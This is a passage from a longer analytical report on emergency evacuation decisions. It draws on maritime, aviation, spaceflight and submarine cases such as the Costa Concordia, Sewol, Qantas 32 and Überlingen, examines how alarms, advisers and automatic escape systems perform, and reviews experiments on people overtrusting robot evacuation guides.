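The information at 22:01 should have been decisive, because it indicated that three compartments were flooded and the ship was designed to survive the flooding of only two adjacent ones. Five were actually flooded, and divers found only days later that the hole was 53 metres long. When the water reached the bulkhead deck, where the watertight walls end, it could spread over the top of them into the next compartment.

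The master had final authority, and staying seemed safer to him. He told prosecutors that he would never have put 4,000 people off the ship until he was almost sure she would sink. His reluctance is understandable, since loading that many people into lifeboats at night is dangerous. Italian law also forbade him to order an abandonment before he had tried every other way to save the ship. But neither the danger nor the law was a reason to delay a muster. He could have called everyone to their muster stations at 22:01 and sent them back to their cabins if the ship had stayed upright.

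The delay made the boats harder to launch. The launching equipment was approved for a list of up to 20 degrees, and by 23:11 the list was approaching 30. By 23:38 everyone had left the bridge, but about 300 people were still aboard. Thirty-two people died in the accident.

In the Marine Casualties Investigative Body's alternative timeline, the general alarm sounds at 22:03, so people could reach their boats while the ship is nearly level. The order to abandon ship follows at 22:39, when the ship runs aground, and everyone could leave by 23:12. The alarm is half an hour earlier than the real one and the order only 15 minutes earlier, so most of the improvement comes from preparing people to leave sooner.

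The reconstruction may underestimate how long the evacuation would have taken. It allows 33 minutes for everyone to get off, but in the real evacuation most people took about 45 minutes, although many had to find their way to the boats in confusion. Seatrade Cruise News describes another report, which found that the order to abandon ship came 43 minutes too late. This implies that the order should have come at about 22:11. Both reports conclude that the master waited too long, but they differ by almost half an hour about when he should have acted.

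A simple rule that recommended mustering when more than two adjacent compartments flooded would have been enough for an advisory system to help here, once someone had entered the engineers' reports. The ship had a stability program, but it was meant for checking how she was loaded and did not calculate how much stability she had left as she flooded. It also failed after the collision, despite having its own backup battery, and then worked only intermittently from 22:10. The rules that applied to the ship did not require flood detectors in the watertight compartments, so an advisory system would have depended on reports from people wading through the lower decks.

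It would also have had difficulty predicting where the ship would end up. The rudder had jammed to starboard, and the wind and current happened to push the ship back towards Giglio, where it came to rest near the harbour. The investigators found no evidence that the master had planned this. If the ship had been in deeper water, far more people might have died while he waited.

Even a perfect recommendation might not have ensured a prompt evacuation. At 22:30 the chief engineer, who had good information about the flooding, effectively acted as an adviser by suggesting that they abandon ship. The alarm sounded three minutes later, and the voyage recorder shows that the master decided to abandon at 22:35. But passengers did not hear the order for another 18 minutes, partly because he was waiting for an anchor. He also wanted passengers to be told that they were going ashore, without the words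 "abandon ship".

The company's crisis coordinator ashore could have acted as a second adviser, but he knew less than the chief engineer because the master had played down the damage until 22:27. Even after that, he never urged the master to evacuate. The court's experts thought he should have done so promptly, according to DW's *Report spreads shipwreck blame*.

### Sewol

The Sewol was carrying 476 people, most of them high-school students, when it heeled over off the south-west coast of South Korea on 16 April 2014. At about 8:52 a student called the emergency number to say the ferry was listing to the left. According to The Diplomat's *The Sewol Ferry Disaster 10 Years Later* (2024), the crew repeatedly told passengers to stay in their cabins. The instruction came from the captain, and Monash University's *#5* notes that nobody withdrew it.

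About half an hour after the student's call, the crew asked traffic controllers ashore whether rescuers could pick the passengers up immediately if they left the ferry. A controller replied that the captain had to decide, because nobody ashore knew the situation aboard. The question was sensible, since the currents were strong and the water cold, and keeping passengers together until boats arrived might have been reasonable for a few minutes. But the captain left on the first coast guard vessel, which arrived soon afterwards, while passengers were still waiting in their cabins. The ferry turned over about an hour and forty minutes after the call, and 304 people died.

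The captain's departure makes it hard to believe he still thought the ship was safer. The danger of leaving had also fallen, because other vessels had come to help. Asia News Network's *2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea left scars that never healed* reports that fishing boats and other commercial vessels rescued more than half of the 172 survivors. Staying became more dangerous with every minute, because on a ship lying on its side a corridor can become a shaft and a cabin door can end up overhead.

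Investigators took eleven years to reach their latest account of why the Sewol capsized. Police and prosecutors at first blamed overloading, renovations that had made the ship top-heavy, and a helmsman's error. In 2025 the Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal concluded that the steering had failed, the cargo had then shifted, and the ship was not stable enough to survive this, according to The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025). Even without knowing the cause, the captain could see that the list was getting worse.

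An advisory system might have put a time limit on the stay-put instruction. It could have measured the list every minute, estimated when people would no longer be able to climb out, and prompted the captain to confirm or cancel the instruction well before then. But a stability calculation based on the ship's official papers could have been badly wrong. The cargo was too heavy and poorly secured, so a model that assumed a normal load would have overestimated her stability. A program that gave this model more weight than the measured list could have reinforced the captain's mistake.

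The adviser would also have needed information about which boats were nearby and how many people they could pick up. The captain had asked for roughly this and received an incomplete answer.

Some of the fault may predate the captain's decision. Evacuation researchers at the University of Greenwich's Fire Safety Engineering Group warned against blaming only a few individuals and called for scrutiny of safety culture in the company and the country's shipping industry. If that culture allowed a ferry to sail overloaded, it might also have allowed the ferry to sail with an untested advisory system and a crew not trained to use it.

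### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine on an Airbus A380 burst four minutes after the plane left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the flight and its aftermath in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

The aircraft's monitoring system produced so many messages that the pilots needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures. Cabin crew could see the damaged wing and leaking fuel, and tried to call the cockpit. The pilots heard the emergency call horn but cancelled it because they mistook it for another system warning. They learned about the leak when one of them went into the cabin to look.

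The crew also had trouble with the onboard program that calculated landing distance. When they first entered the data, using the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, the program gave no result because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. It had applied a safety margin separately for each failure. The crew tried again with the aircraft's true weight, 41 tonnes above the maximum. At weights above the maximum, the program applied the margin only once, and it calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed on that basis and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. The program was meant to be cautious, but its designers had not prepared it for so many failures at once.

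On the ground, the crew had to choose between sending everyone down the escape slides and keeping them aboard. Fuel was leaking from the left wing. The brakes on one set of wheels were at 900°C and getting hotter, and the outer left engine would not shut down. When the pilots switched off the other engines, they were left with one working cockpit display and one working radio. They took two or three minutes to contact the fire commander outside. His firefighters were already covering the fuel with foam.

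The captain had the authority to choose how people would leave. He and his crew chose stairs on the right, away from the leak and the running engine. They opened only one door and posted cabin crew at the others with the slides armed in case a fire started.

- 13 minutes after landing, the pilots asked for stairs.
- At 35 minutes, the stairs arrived.
- At about 50 minutes, the first passengers left.
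- About an hour later, the last passengers were off.
- About three hours after landing, firefighters finally stopped the engine with foam.

The cabin became very hot during the wait because the air conditioning had no power, as Air & Space Magazine's *Cool-Headed Qantas Dudes* describes. But evacuating could have injured people. The ATSB cites an American study of emergency evacuations in which 2% of the people involved had serious injuries and 6% had minor ones. At those rates, using the slides would have caused serious injuries to about nine of the 469 people and minor injuries to 28. This is only a rough guide, because some of the injuries in the study came from the emergencies themselves, such as smoke inhalation.

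A Boeing 747 had three small brake fires after landing at Sydney, and an overwing slide failed during the evacuation. Three passengers and a pilot suffered serious injuries in the accident, according to the ATSB (2005).

The ATSB concluded that the stairs were probably the safest option for Flight 32, because there was no sign of an immediate threat and the crew could order an evacuation at any time. A small risk remained. Firefighters saw smoke and thought a fire was starting in the landing gear, but a later inspection found no evidence of one.

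An automated adviser could have tracked the brake temperature, combined it with the firefighters' reports and reminded the crew how often slides injure people. It could not have seen the fuel or the foam directly, and it might have lost power along with the displays. A simple rule to evacuate whenever fuel leaks near hot brakes would have led to the more dangerous choice. The fire commander was the best source of information, so a second working radio might have helped the crew more than an automated adviser.

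### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study disasters. Suppose the masters of 100 damaged ships each wait an hour before deciding whether to leave, and 90 stay afloat while ten sink with people aboard. There may be ten long reports criticising the delay and none about the other 90 ships. Anyone who read only the reports would conclude that waiting is nearly always fatal, although it did no harm on 90 of the 100 ships. Early evacuations in which nobody dies are just as easy to miss.

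US Sailing's inquiry into the Bermuda yachts is a useful exception, because nobody died or was injured. Flight 32 is a partial exception. The ATSB investigated it because an engine had burst, and its 302-page report is mainly about why the engine burst and how that damaged the aircraft, with only a few pages on the choice between slides and stairs.

Hindsight can also distort judgments of these decisions. Once readers know that a ship capsized, every earlier sign of flooding seems to point to it, and the signs that she might survive are easy to forget. It is fairer to ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the crew knew at the time. The Costa Concordia's master still fails this test, because he knew at 22:01 that more compartments had flooded than his ship could survive. The Fastnet crews' decisions are more defensible, because they could not have known that 19 of the 24 abandoned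 yachts would stay afloat, and some had good reason to think that their own was sinking.

The same test should apply to decisions that turned out well. The good outcome on Flight 32 does not show how large the risk was. If the brakes had set fire to the fuel, the crew's choice would have looked reckless, even though it would have been based on the same evidence.

Investigators cannot observe what would have happened if a crew had chosen differently, but they can simulate it, as the Italian report did with its flooding model, or compare similar cases, as the Fastnet inquiry did across a fleet. The Fastnet comparison is biased because the crews who left were probably on the worst-damaged yachts. Only survivors could answer the questionnaires, so the inquiry also lacked accounts from the people who died, who might have explained the deadliest decisions.

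Records of how people reached their decisions are often poor. Flight 32's voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and continued recording while the engine ran, so it overwrote the conversation around the engine failure. According to the captain's website, QF32 (2013), the ATSB report gives excellent details of what the pilots did, but not why or how they did it. Designers of advisory systems need that information, because a crew who ignored a warning need different help from a crew who never noticed it.

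### Delay and premature departure

These four cases suggest when leaving too late or too early is likely to be deadly, but they were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show which mistake is more common. On the Costa Concordia and the Sewol, the growing list made it harder to leave, and people who waited lost their escape routes. In the Fastnet Race, crews could not reverse the decision to leave, which often put them somewhere more dangerous than the yacht. On Flight 32, the foam and the armed slides kept evacuation possible while the crew waited.

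The leaving threshold compares the risks of staying and leaving at a single moment. A crew also needs to know how quickly those risks are changing and how much time is left to get out. An estimate that the Sewol's passengers had ten minutes left to climb out of their cabins would have been more useful than an exact probability that the ship would sink.

The evidence against delay is strongest for preparatory actions. Calling passengers to their muster stations at 22:01 would not have committed the Costa Concordia's master to abandoning ship, and according to the investigators' reconstruction, it could have saved everyone. These cases don't support putting people into boats or rafts at the first sign of damage. The Fastnet deaths are evidence against doing so in a storm, though the Bermuda crews were right to leave yachts that were still floating.

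An adviser's information would probably have helped the Fastnet skippers most, because they had to guess whether a rolled yacht would float. It would have helped less on the Costa Concordia, where the master already had enough information to muster his passengers but did not act on it. The crew of Flight 32 made a good decision without an adviser, and a system too quick to recommend evacuation could have led them to a worse one.

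## Alarms, advisers and automatic escape systems in service

A few machines already warn, advise or act when a crew is in danger. The ammonia alarm on the International Space Station mainly warns, while the escape system on a Soyuz rocket can pull the crew clear automatically. The US Navy has developed a program to advise survivors in sunken submarines, and airliners carry a collision-avoidance system whose instructions pilots must normally follow. Only some of these machines deal with evacuation, and few have been used in a real emergency.

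### A false alarm on the space station

The station cools its electronics with water, which passes its heat to ammonia in heat exchangers outside the hull. Ammonia can kill quickly, so engineers keep it out of the cabin, but if a heat exchanger broke, ammonia could enter the water pipes and then the air. According to *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015), the signs of a rapid leak are that the water loop's storage tank fills up and then the cabin pressure suddenly rises.

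On 14 January 2015 the reading for one of these tanks jumped to 55%, and the station's software raised the alarm. The software also turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules to stop ammonia from spreading. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* gives the time of the alarm as 2:49 a.m. in Houston. Two seconds later, three cards failed in the computer relay that supplied the reading, so flight controllers could no longer see how full the tank was.

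The crew did not wait for the controllers to investigate. Tobias and McMillan (2023), in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions*, explain that crews train to assume any unexpected toxic-atmosphere alarm means ammonia. They memorise the response because an emergency may happen while they are out of contact with the ground. The Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti wrote in her European Space Agency (ESA) logbook that she noticed no smell of ammonia but "certainly didn't sniff around much". She put on an oxygen mask and went with three colleagues to join two cosmonauts in the Russian segment, which has no ammonia system. The crew checked that nobody was missing and closed the hatch.

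A few minutes later Houston declared a false alarm, because the controllers could find no other sign of a leak and suspected a computer fault. The crew went back and began putting away the emergency equipment. Then the controllers saw a slight rise in cabin pressure and ordered everyone out again. Cristoforetti believed that as the hatch closed, they all thought they might never reopen it.

By 6 a.m. controllers in Houston were telling the crew that the alarm might be false, according to collectSPACE's *Ammonia leak alarm on space station has crew evacuate to Russian segment* (2015). The controllers later restarted the relay, and the tank reading was then normal. Shortly after 2 p.m. two astronauts in masks tested the air in the US segment and found no ammonia. SpaceNews reports that the crew returned 11 hours after the alarm, but NASA's flight directors say nine hours.

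Houston, rather than the crew, disputed the alarm, since the crew had almost no evidence of their own. Houston's assessment went from "false alarm" to "possible leak" and back. Its first all-clear was correct but risky, because controllers gave it within minutes, while the tank reading was missing. Harding notes that a slow leak might put no measurable ammonia into the air for up to a day.

The evacuation itself probably caused the rise in pressure that changed Houston's mind. Harding suggests that the stopped ventilation, the equipment shutdown and the breathing masks, which release oxygen into the cabin, may all have contributed. The station's programme manager told CBS News, in *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015), that the rise had "looked like a no-kidding pressure increase".

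Anyone interpreting readings after an automatic shutdown has to allow for the shutdown's effect on those readings. As an invented example, suppose the controllers thought there was a 5% chance of a leak, and believed that a pressure rise was ten times as likely with a leak as without one. Seeing the pressure rise would increase the probability of a leak to about 34%. But if the emergency response raises the pressure anyway, the rise is about as likely without a leak as with one, and the probability should stay near 5%.

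A direct measurement of ammonia in the US segment's air would have settled the question sooner. The only instrument that could take one was in the Japanese module, and Harding reports that nobody had plugged it in. The crew could not plug it in from the other side of the hatch.

### What the false alarm cost

The crew lost a day's work, but no research. Cristoforetti thought they were lucky, because an alarm one day earlier would have ruined her cell experiment. The retreat was fairly safe and easy to undo, and the crew could still have left the station because their Soyuz return capsules were docked to the Russian segment. Since moving involved so little danger, the leaving threshold was very low, and it made sense to retreat after a single alarm.

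The ground team reduced the pressure in the suspect ammonia loop but did not vent the ammonia into space, because that step needed better evidence. Cristoforetti wrote that venting would have crippled the station for a long time. Even shutting down the loop's pump meant that the controllers had to turn off some equipment before it overheated.

A NASA spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor (*Astronauts find no leak in US module of space station*) that false ammonia alarms had forced crews out of the US segment twice before. Counting this one, three false alarms in more than 15 years is a small burden when each takes up a day, but it would be a poor record for a system that sent the crew back to Earth each time.

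### How long until the air runs out

The station also has a simple adviser for a different emergency, a leak of air into space. Its computers estimate the "reserve time", which is how long the crew have before the cabin pressure falls too low. Tobias and McMillan give a formula that amounts to:

reserve time = (current pressure / rate of fall) × ln(current pressure / minimum pressure)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula assumes that the leak slows as the pressure drops. The minimum pressure is 490 millimetres of mercury. If the pressure is 760 millimetres and falling by 2 millimetres a minute, the crew have about 167 minutes.

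To find the leak, the crew close hatches and watch which part of the station keeps losing air. Each closed hatch reduces the volume of air connected to the leak, so the pressure there falls faster. If they halved that volume at the start, they would have only about 83 minutes. When ten minutes or less remain, they must stop searching and retreat to a sealed area, which may be their return capsules.

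The crew also work out the reserve time by hand, with a pressure gauge, a watch and a printed chart, so they can check the computer's figure and manage without it if it fails. The ten-minute rule also means they don't have to argue, while the air is escaping, about when to give up.

### SEAREX and the Guard Book

Survivors in a sunken submarine often have longer to decide than an astronaut who hears the ammonia alarm, but they can't go back inside if they leave too soon. The Royal Navy gave them a paper decision aid, the Guard Book. Kargher and colleagues describe it as a collection of flow charts, instructions and worksheets that the senior survivor fills in in pencil.

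In October 1996 the US Navy asked its submarine medical laboratory to develop a similar guide. The laboratory went beyond a paper guide and developed a computer program, SEAREX, because paper limits how complicated a calculation can be and leaves the survivor to remember unfamiliar tasks. SEAREX also holds the reference documents, and rescuers on the surface can use it.

To advise on escape, such a program needs information on the depth, the pressure and gases inside, any flooding or radiation, the number of survivors and their remaining supplies. Lamb and DiRenzo (2004), in *The Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory*, describe a scenario in which the senior person in each compartment enters readings from gas analysers into a handheld computer, and the software calculates how much time is left before everyone must escape.

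Such an adviser might apply a rule like the Royal Navy's policy in the 1980s. According to *Escape and Rescue from Royal Navy Submarines* (Adams and Withey, 1988), survivors should wait until they know that rescuers have arrived on the surface, unless worsening conditions force them out.

Air pressure inside the vessel makes it harder to decide when to escape. Adams and Withey put the limit for safe escape at about 180 metres if the air inside is at normal pressure. After about 12 hours at a higher pressure, survivors have absorbed as much extra nitrogen as their bodies can hold, and can escape safely only from a shallower depth.

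Escape also takes a long time. In the British system, one person at a time enters a small tower, which floods until its hatch opens. The others must then drain it before the next person can enter. Each cycle takes three to four minutes, so 60 survivors with one tower would need three to four hours. A program that calculated when the air would become deadly would have to recommend starting the escape at least that long beforehand.

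Radiation can make the decision more urgent. *A Critical Review of Casualties from Non-Combat Submarine Incidents* (Whybourn, Fothergill and colleagues, 2019) reports that survivors should begin to escape if the dose rate is rising rapidly or is around 200 milligrays an hour. A total dose of one to two grays is considered acceptable compared with the other dangers of a sunken submarine. At 200 milligrays an hour, survivors would receive that dose in five to ten hours, whereas the US Navy aims to begin a rescue within 96 hours.

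To compare staying with leaving, an adviser also needs the risk of death during and after an escape. Existing models predict how often escapers will develop decompression sickness, but not how many will die. Loveman and Edney (2021), in *Predicting the effect of decompression sickness on survival following submarine tower escape*, calculated a probability of survival by combining those predictions with expert estimates of how each symptom would affect someone at the surface. An adviser can use this probability directly to calculate the leaving threshold. The expert estimates were for mild weather, so leaving in a rough sea would be more dangerous than the probability suggests.

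Waiting to leave can also be fatal. ibiblio's *Section XXII*, a review of past submarine accidents, covers 390 men who survived the initial accident but were not rescued by chamber or by raising the bow. About 250 of them died inside the submarines. Carbon dioxide probably killed most of these men, some because they waited too long to escape.

### Who decides in the submarine

Kargher and colleagues wanted SEAREX to spare the senior survivor from remembering rarely used procedures and to estimate risks he had never faced, but they wanted him to remain responsible for the crew.

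He may find that responsibility hard to exercise. The program exists because he lacks experience of sunken submarines, which also makes it hard for him to tell when its advice is wrong. The paper worksheet makes this easier, because a survivor who writes in each number can see which one led to the result. If he knows that the gas analyser is damaged, he can redo the sheet without its reading.

No survivors in a sunken submarine are known to have used either SEAREX or the Guard Book. This is almost certain for the American versions, because the US Navy last had a submarine sink in 1968, according to Whybourn and colleagues, and did not ask for a guide until 1996. The last British submarine to sink was HMS Artemis, at her moorings in 1971. Three men were trapped inside and escaped, but no known account mentions a Guard Book.

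Tests are a limited substitute. In the week-long trial of laptops for SEAREX, the computers mostly ran a simple program that showed they were still working, and divers entered the chamber only twice to start SEAREX and try the keyboards. In a separate test of power supplies, one battery lasted nearly five days and the other nearly seven, against a target of seven. Crews have also spent days in simulated sunken submarines, but Whybourn and colleagues note that researchers cannot ethically recreate the worst conditions.

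The paper version seems to have outlasted the program. It needs no battery and is still usable after it gets wet and is dried out. In 2019 Whybourn and colleagues described Guard Books for each compartment of every class of US submarine. The Naval Safety Command's *Submarine Deck Safety Checklist* (2026) includes checks that the Guard Book is current and the gas monitor is charged, but does not mention an advisory computer. This is only weak evidence that the Navy dropped SEAREX, because the computer could appear on another list.

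Neither paper nor software can make up for poor estimates. Whybourn and colleagues say one of the Navy's weaknesses is the reliability of calculations of how long survivors can stay. After the search for the Argentine submarine San Juan, which disappeared in 2017, the Navy also doubted that rescuers could meet its target times everywhere in the world. The senior survivor would therefore be comparing two uncertain estimates, how long survivors can stay and how long rescue will take.

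### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has more authority than an adviser. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. If a collision seems likely, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

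On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated his order and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft, most of them schoolchildren.

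The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do, because his screen did not show it, the Tupolev's crew did not mention it, and he did not take in the Boeing crew's report, which came 13 seconds before the collision. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's manuals also gave them reason to follow the controller's instructions over those from TCAS.

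A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001, and about 100 people were hurt when one pilot dived to avoid the other plane. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures to give TCAS priority over a controller's instructions.

Engineers also had to improve TCAS itself. At Überlingen it did not reverse its instructions even though both aircraft were descending. A later version is better at detecting this situation and reversing the instructions, so that a pilot who follows them is not flying towards one who doesn't.

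Überlingen was not an evacuation case, because nobody was deciding whether to leave the aircraft and TCAS did not have to compare one set of dangers with another. Pilots also have a special reason to obey TCAS, since the other aircraft's instruction is based on the assumption that they will. By contrast, a ship's master who rejects a program's advice to muster does not make the same advice more dangerous for another ship to follow.

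The problem of two advisers does carry over to ships. A program aboard a flooding ship might recommend abandoning ship while an expert ashore tells the master to stay. If the expert can't see the program's recommendation, he may repeat his own advice without realising that the two conflict, as the controller did. The master would also need to know in advance how to weigh them, because he may have little time to decide.

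### Launch escape

A Soyuz capsule has rockets that can pull it away from a failing launcher. The rockets have fired for two crews, once on a command from the ground and once automatically.

On 26 September 1983, shortly before Soyuz T-10-1 was due to launch, fuel spilled and caught fire at the base of the rocket. Inside the capsule, Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov felt unusual vibrations but could not see the fire, and they had no means of starting the escape system. The fire burned through the cables that would have carried the command from the control room, so two controllers had to send it by radio, each acting separately within a few seconds of the other. The escape rockets fired, and the launcher exploded seconds later. The men survived an acceleration of 14 to 17 times normal gravity and landed about four kilometres away.

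Requiring two people to act guarded against an accidental escape, but it used up some of the few seconds available, and the capsule got clear with almost no time to spare.

The automatic escape system on Soyuz MS-10 acted without anyone's approval. On 11 October 2018, about two minutes after lift-off, one of the rocket's four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the centre of the rocket. Investigators blamed a sensor that workers had bent during assembly. The escape system detected the failure and pulled the capsule clear. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed unhurt about 20 minutes after lift-off.

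Automatic escape systems can also fire when they shouldn't. In December 1966, controllers called off the launch of an early Soyuz with nobody aboard, and ground staff returned to the pad. The escape system was still active, though there was no crew to save, and about half an hour later it went off and started a fire. The rocket exploded, killing at least one person. The usual explanation is that the rocket's gyroscopes were still running and registered a tilt as the Earth turned.

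NASA's rules let a crew start an abort or override the automation, on the assumption that people sometimes have time to intervene. Titov and Strekalov would have needed an abort button and a view of the fire to intervene, and Ovchinin and Hague had hardly any time to do so.

### The Autoland emergency

Garmin's Autoland, which takes over a small aircraft when its pilot cannot fly, is a working example of an incapacity exception. A passenger can activate Autoland with a button, or it can start by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engines.

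On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Garmin's Autoland system started automatically because the cabin pressure had fallen below a safe level. It broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely. Garmin said this was the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

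The pilots could have taken back control by disconnecting the system. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they chose to leave it on and monitor it because they were among mountains in icy cloud and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also said the system could only be fully on or fully off, so the pilots could not use some of its functions and handle the rest themselves.

The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in bad conditions, but weaker evidence that it saved anyone, because the pilots had several minutes and a supply of oxygen and might well have landed safely by themselves. The Royal Australian Air Force, though, presents the landing as a lesson in how trusted automation can preserve "human decision space when seconds matter".

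The incident also shows how an incapacity exception can take effect by mistake. Low cabin pressure is a reasonable trigger because it often makes pilots unconscious, but here it led to a false report. Controllers cleared the way for an aircraft they believed nobody was flying, and no harm resulted. On a ship, a similar error could start an evacuation while the master was awake and had good reasons for staying. Autoland limits the harm from such errors by letting a conscious pilot take over at any time before landing.

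### Time, false alarms and reversibility

| Case | Time to decide | Likely result of a false alarm | Can people undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station ammonia alarm | Seconds to put on a mask, minutes to retreat | A day's lost work | Yes |
| Sunken submarine | Hours or days, sometimes much less | Deaths in an unnecessary escape | No |
| TCAS | 15 to 35 seconds | A change of height, occasionally injuries | Yes |
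| Soyuz launch escape | Seconds | A lost mission and a violent ride | No |
| Autoland | Minutes | An unplanned landing and delays to other aircraft | Yes, until it lands |

Launch escape is automatic because time is short. Autoland has minutes to work with, but it is automatic because the pilot may be unable to act at all, and a conscious pilot can easily cancel it if it activates by mistake.

Submarine escape is the hardest case for automation. A false alarm could kill people, nobody can undo an escape, and the crew usually have time to think. An advisory system therefore suits submarines better than one with the power to act. Even in sudden flooding, an automatic order would save little time, because the crew would still have to climb into the escape tower one by one.

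On the space station, a false alarm does little harm and the crew can reverse the retreat, so the alarm doesn't have to be very reliable for them to obey it. A ship's muster is similar. Launching the lifeboats is more dangerous and harder to reverse, like a submarine escape, so a record of good automatic musters would be weak evidence that a machine should be allowed to launch them.

These cases are too few to give reliable rates. The escape rockets worked both times a Soyuz crew needed them, but a system that failed three times in ten would still work twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The station has had three false ammonia alarms and no real leak, so we can't estimate how often its software would miss a leak, and SEAREX has no track record.

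These cases also leave out the most important disagreement, in which a crew refuses a machine's recommendation to evacuate because they think it is wrong. On the space station, the crew obeyed the alarm and then Houston. The King Air's pilots agreed to let Autoland continue. The Tupolev's crew did reject a machine's instruction, but they were following another person's order and not their own judgement of the danger.

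TCAS comes closest to having enough data. It issues instructions often enough, and flight recorders capture enough detail, for airlines to check how quickly pilots respond and how often they do the opposite of what they are told. Most of these encounters would not have ended in a collision whatever the pilots did, so the recordings are better evidence of whether pilots comply than of how many lives are saved when they do.

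## Experiments on following and rejecting a machine's advice

Researchers have studied what volunteers do when they have reason to doubt a machine's advice, usually with a robot advising them in a building. The volunteers often followed the machine when they had good reason not to. In other experiments, people ignored a machine after it made a single mistake.

### A guide robot in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment, which took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know its real purpose. They followed a robot to a conference room, where they completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. Half of the 26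 people in the main experiment saw it perform badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it sometimes went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

While each volunteer was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier.

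The researchers had expected the guide's mistakes to deter people from following it. The sample was only 26 people, so the true refusal rate could still be about one in ten, but even that would be low for a guide that had just got lost.

Sixteen more volunteers took part in follow-up tests of other failures. For some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, all five who did not must have been in the follow-up tests. Most of the people the robot directed to the dark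 room still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The volunteers overtrusted the robot. The researchers suggest that it became an authority figure under time pressure. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believed that such machines know more than they really do and never make mistakes.

The volunteers may instead have trusted the experimenters. A volunteer in a university building has good reason to think that the staff will not let a robot lead anyone into a fire. Someone who heard that the robot had broken down might see it pointing and assume that the staff had repaired it. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about robots but still relevant to ships, where a crew might trust an evacuation program because their company installed it and an inspector approved it.

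Following the robot may also have been sensible. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, so an exit at the back could easily have seemed safer. The robot's earlier mistake in finding a conference room was limited evidence about whether it knew the way out. This explanation doesn't work for the dark room, but only a few people faced that choice. A comparison group who met the same smoke without a robot would help separate these explanations.

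### Later experiments with guide robots

People were much less forgiving in an online experiment reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). Volunteers tried to escape from a virtual maze twice, under time pressure, and chose before each attempt whether to use a robot guide. A good robot found the exit in 30 seconds. One bad robot took 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance, and people who reported trusting the robot were much more likely to use it.

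Rejecting the robot after a failure was the right choice in this experiment because, although the volunteers did not know it, each robot performed as well or as badly in the second maze as in the first. But the volunteers had to recognise a failure before they could learn from it, and in pilot tests some people followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes. A crew might take even longer to recognise a bad flooding forecast, because a wrong number on a screen can look correct.

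Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people in a simulated office. A robot took each person to a meeting room, either directly or by an obviously inefficient route. An emergency then began, and the person had 40 seconds to get out. In half of the tests, a crowd of animated figures ran away from the exit that the robot recommended. Some robots led the person all the way, while others stood at junctions and pointed to the next robot.

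| Share of people who followed | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads, after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point, after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

When a robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 with one. People seem more willing to abandon a guide they doubt when they can follow somebody else. The two exits were equally far away, so neither choice was wrong. The low rates of following for the pointing robots matter for ships, because a program on the bridge can point people to the lifeboats but cannot lead them there.

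People followed much more often in a real building. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm while unsuspecting volunteers were taking part in what seemed to be a different experiment. A robot then offered to take them to a distant, less familiar exit. Of 112 people tested alone or in groups, about 95% followed. (The 14 people in the evacuation model described earlier came from one part of this research.)

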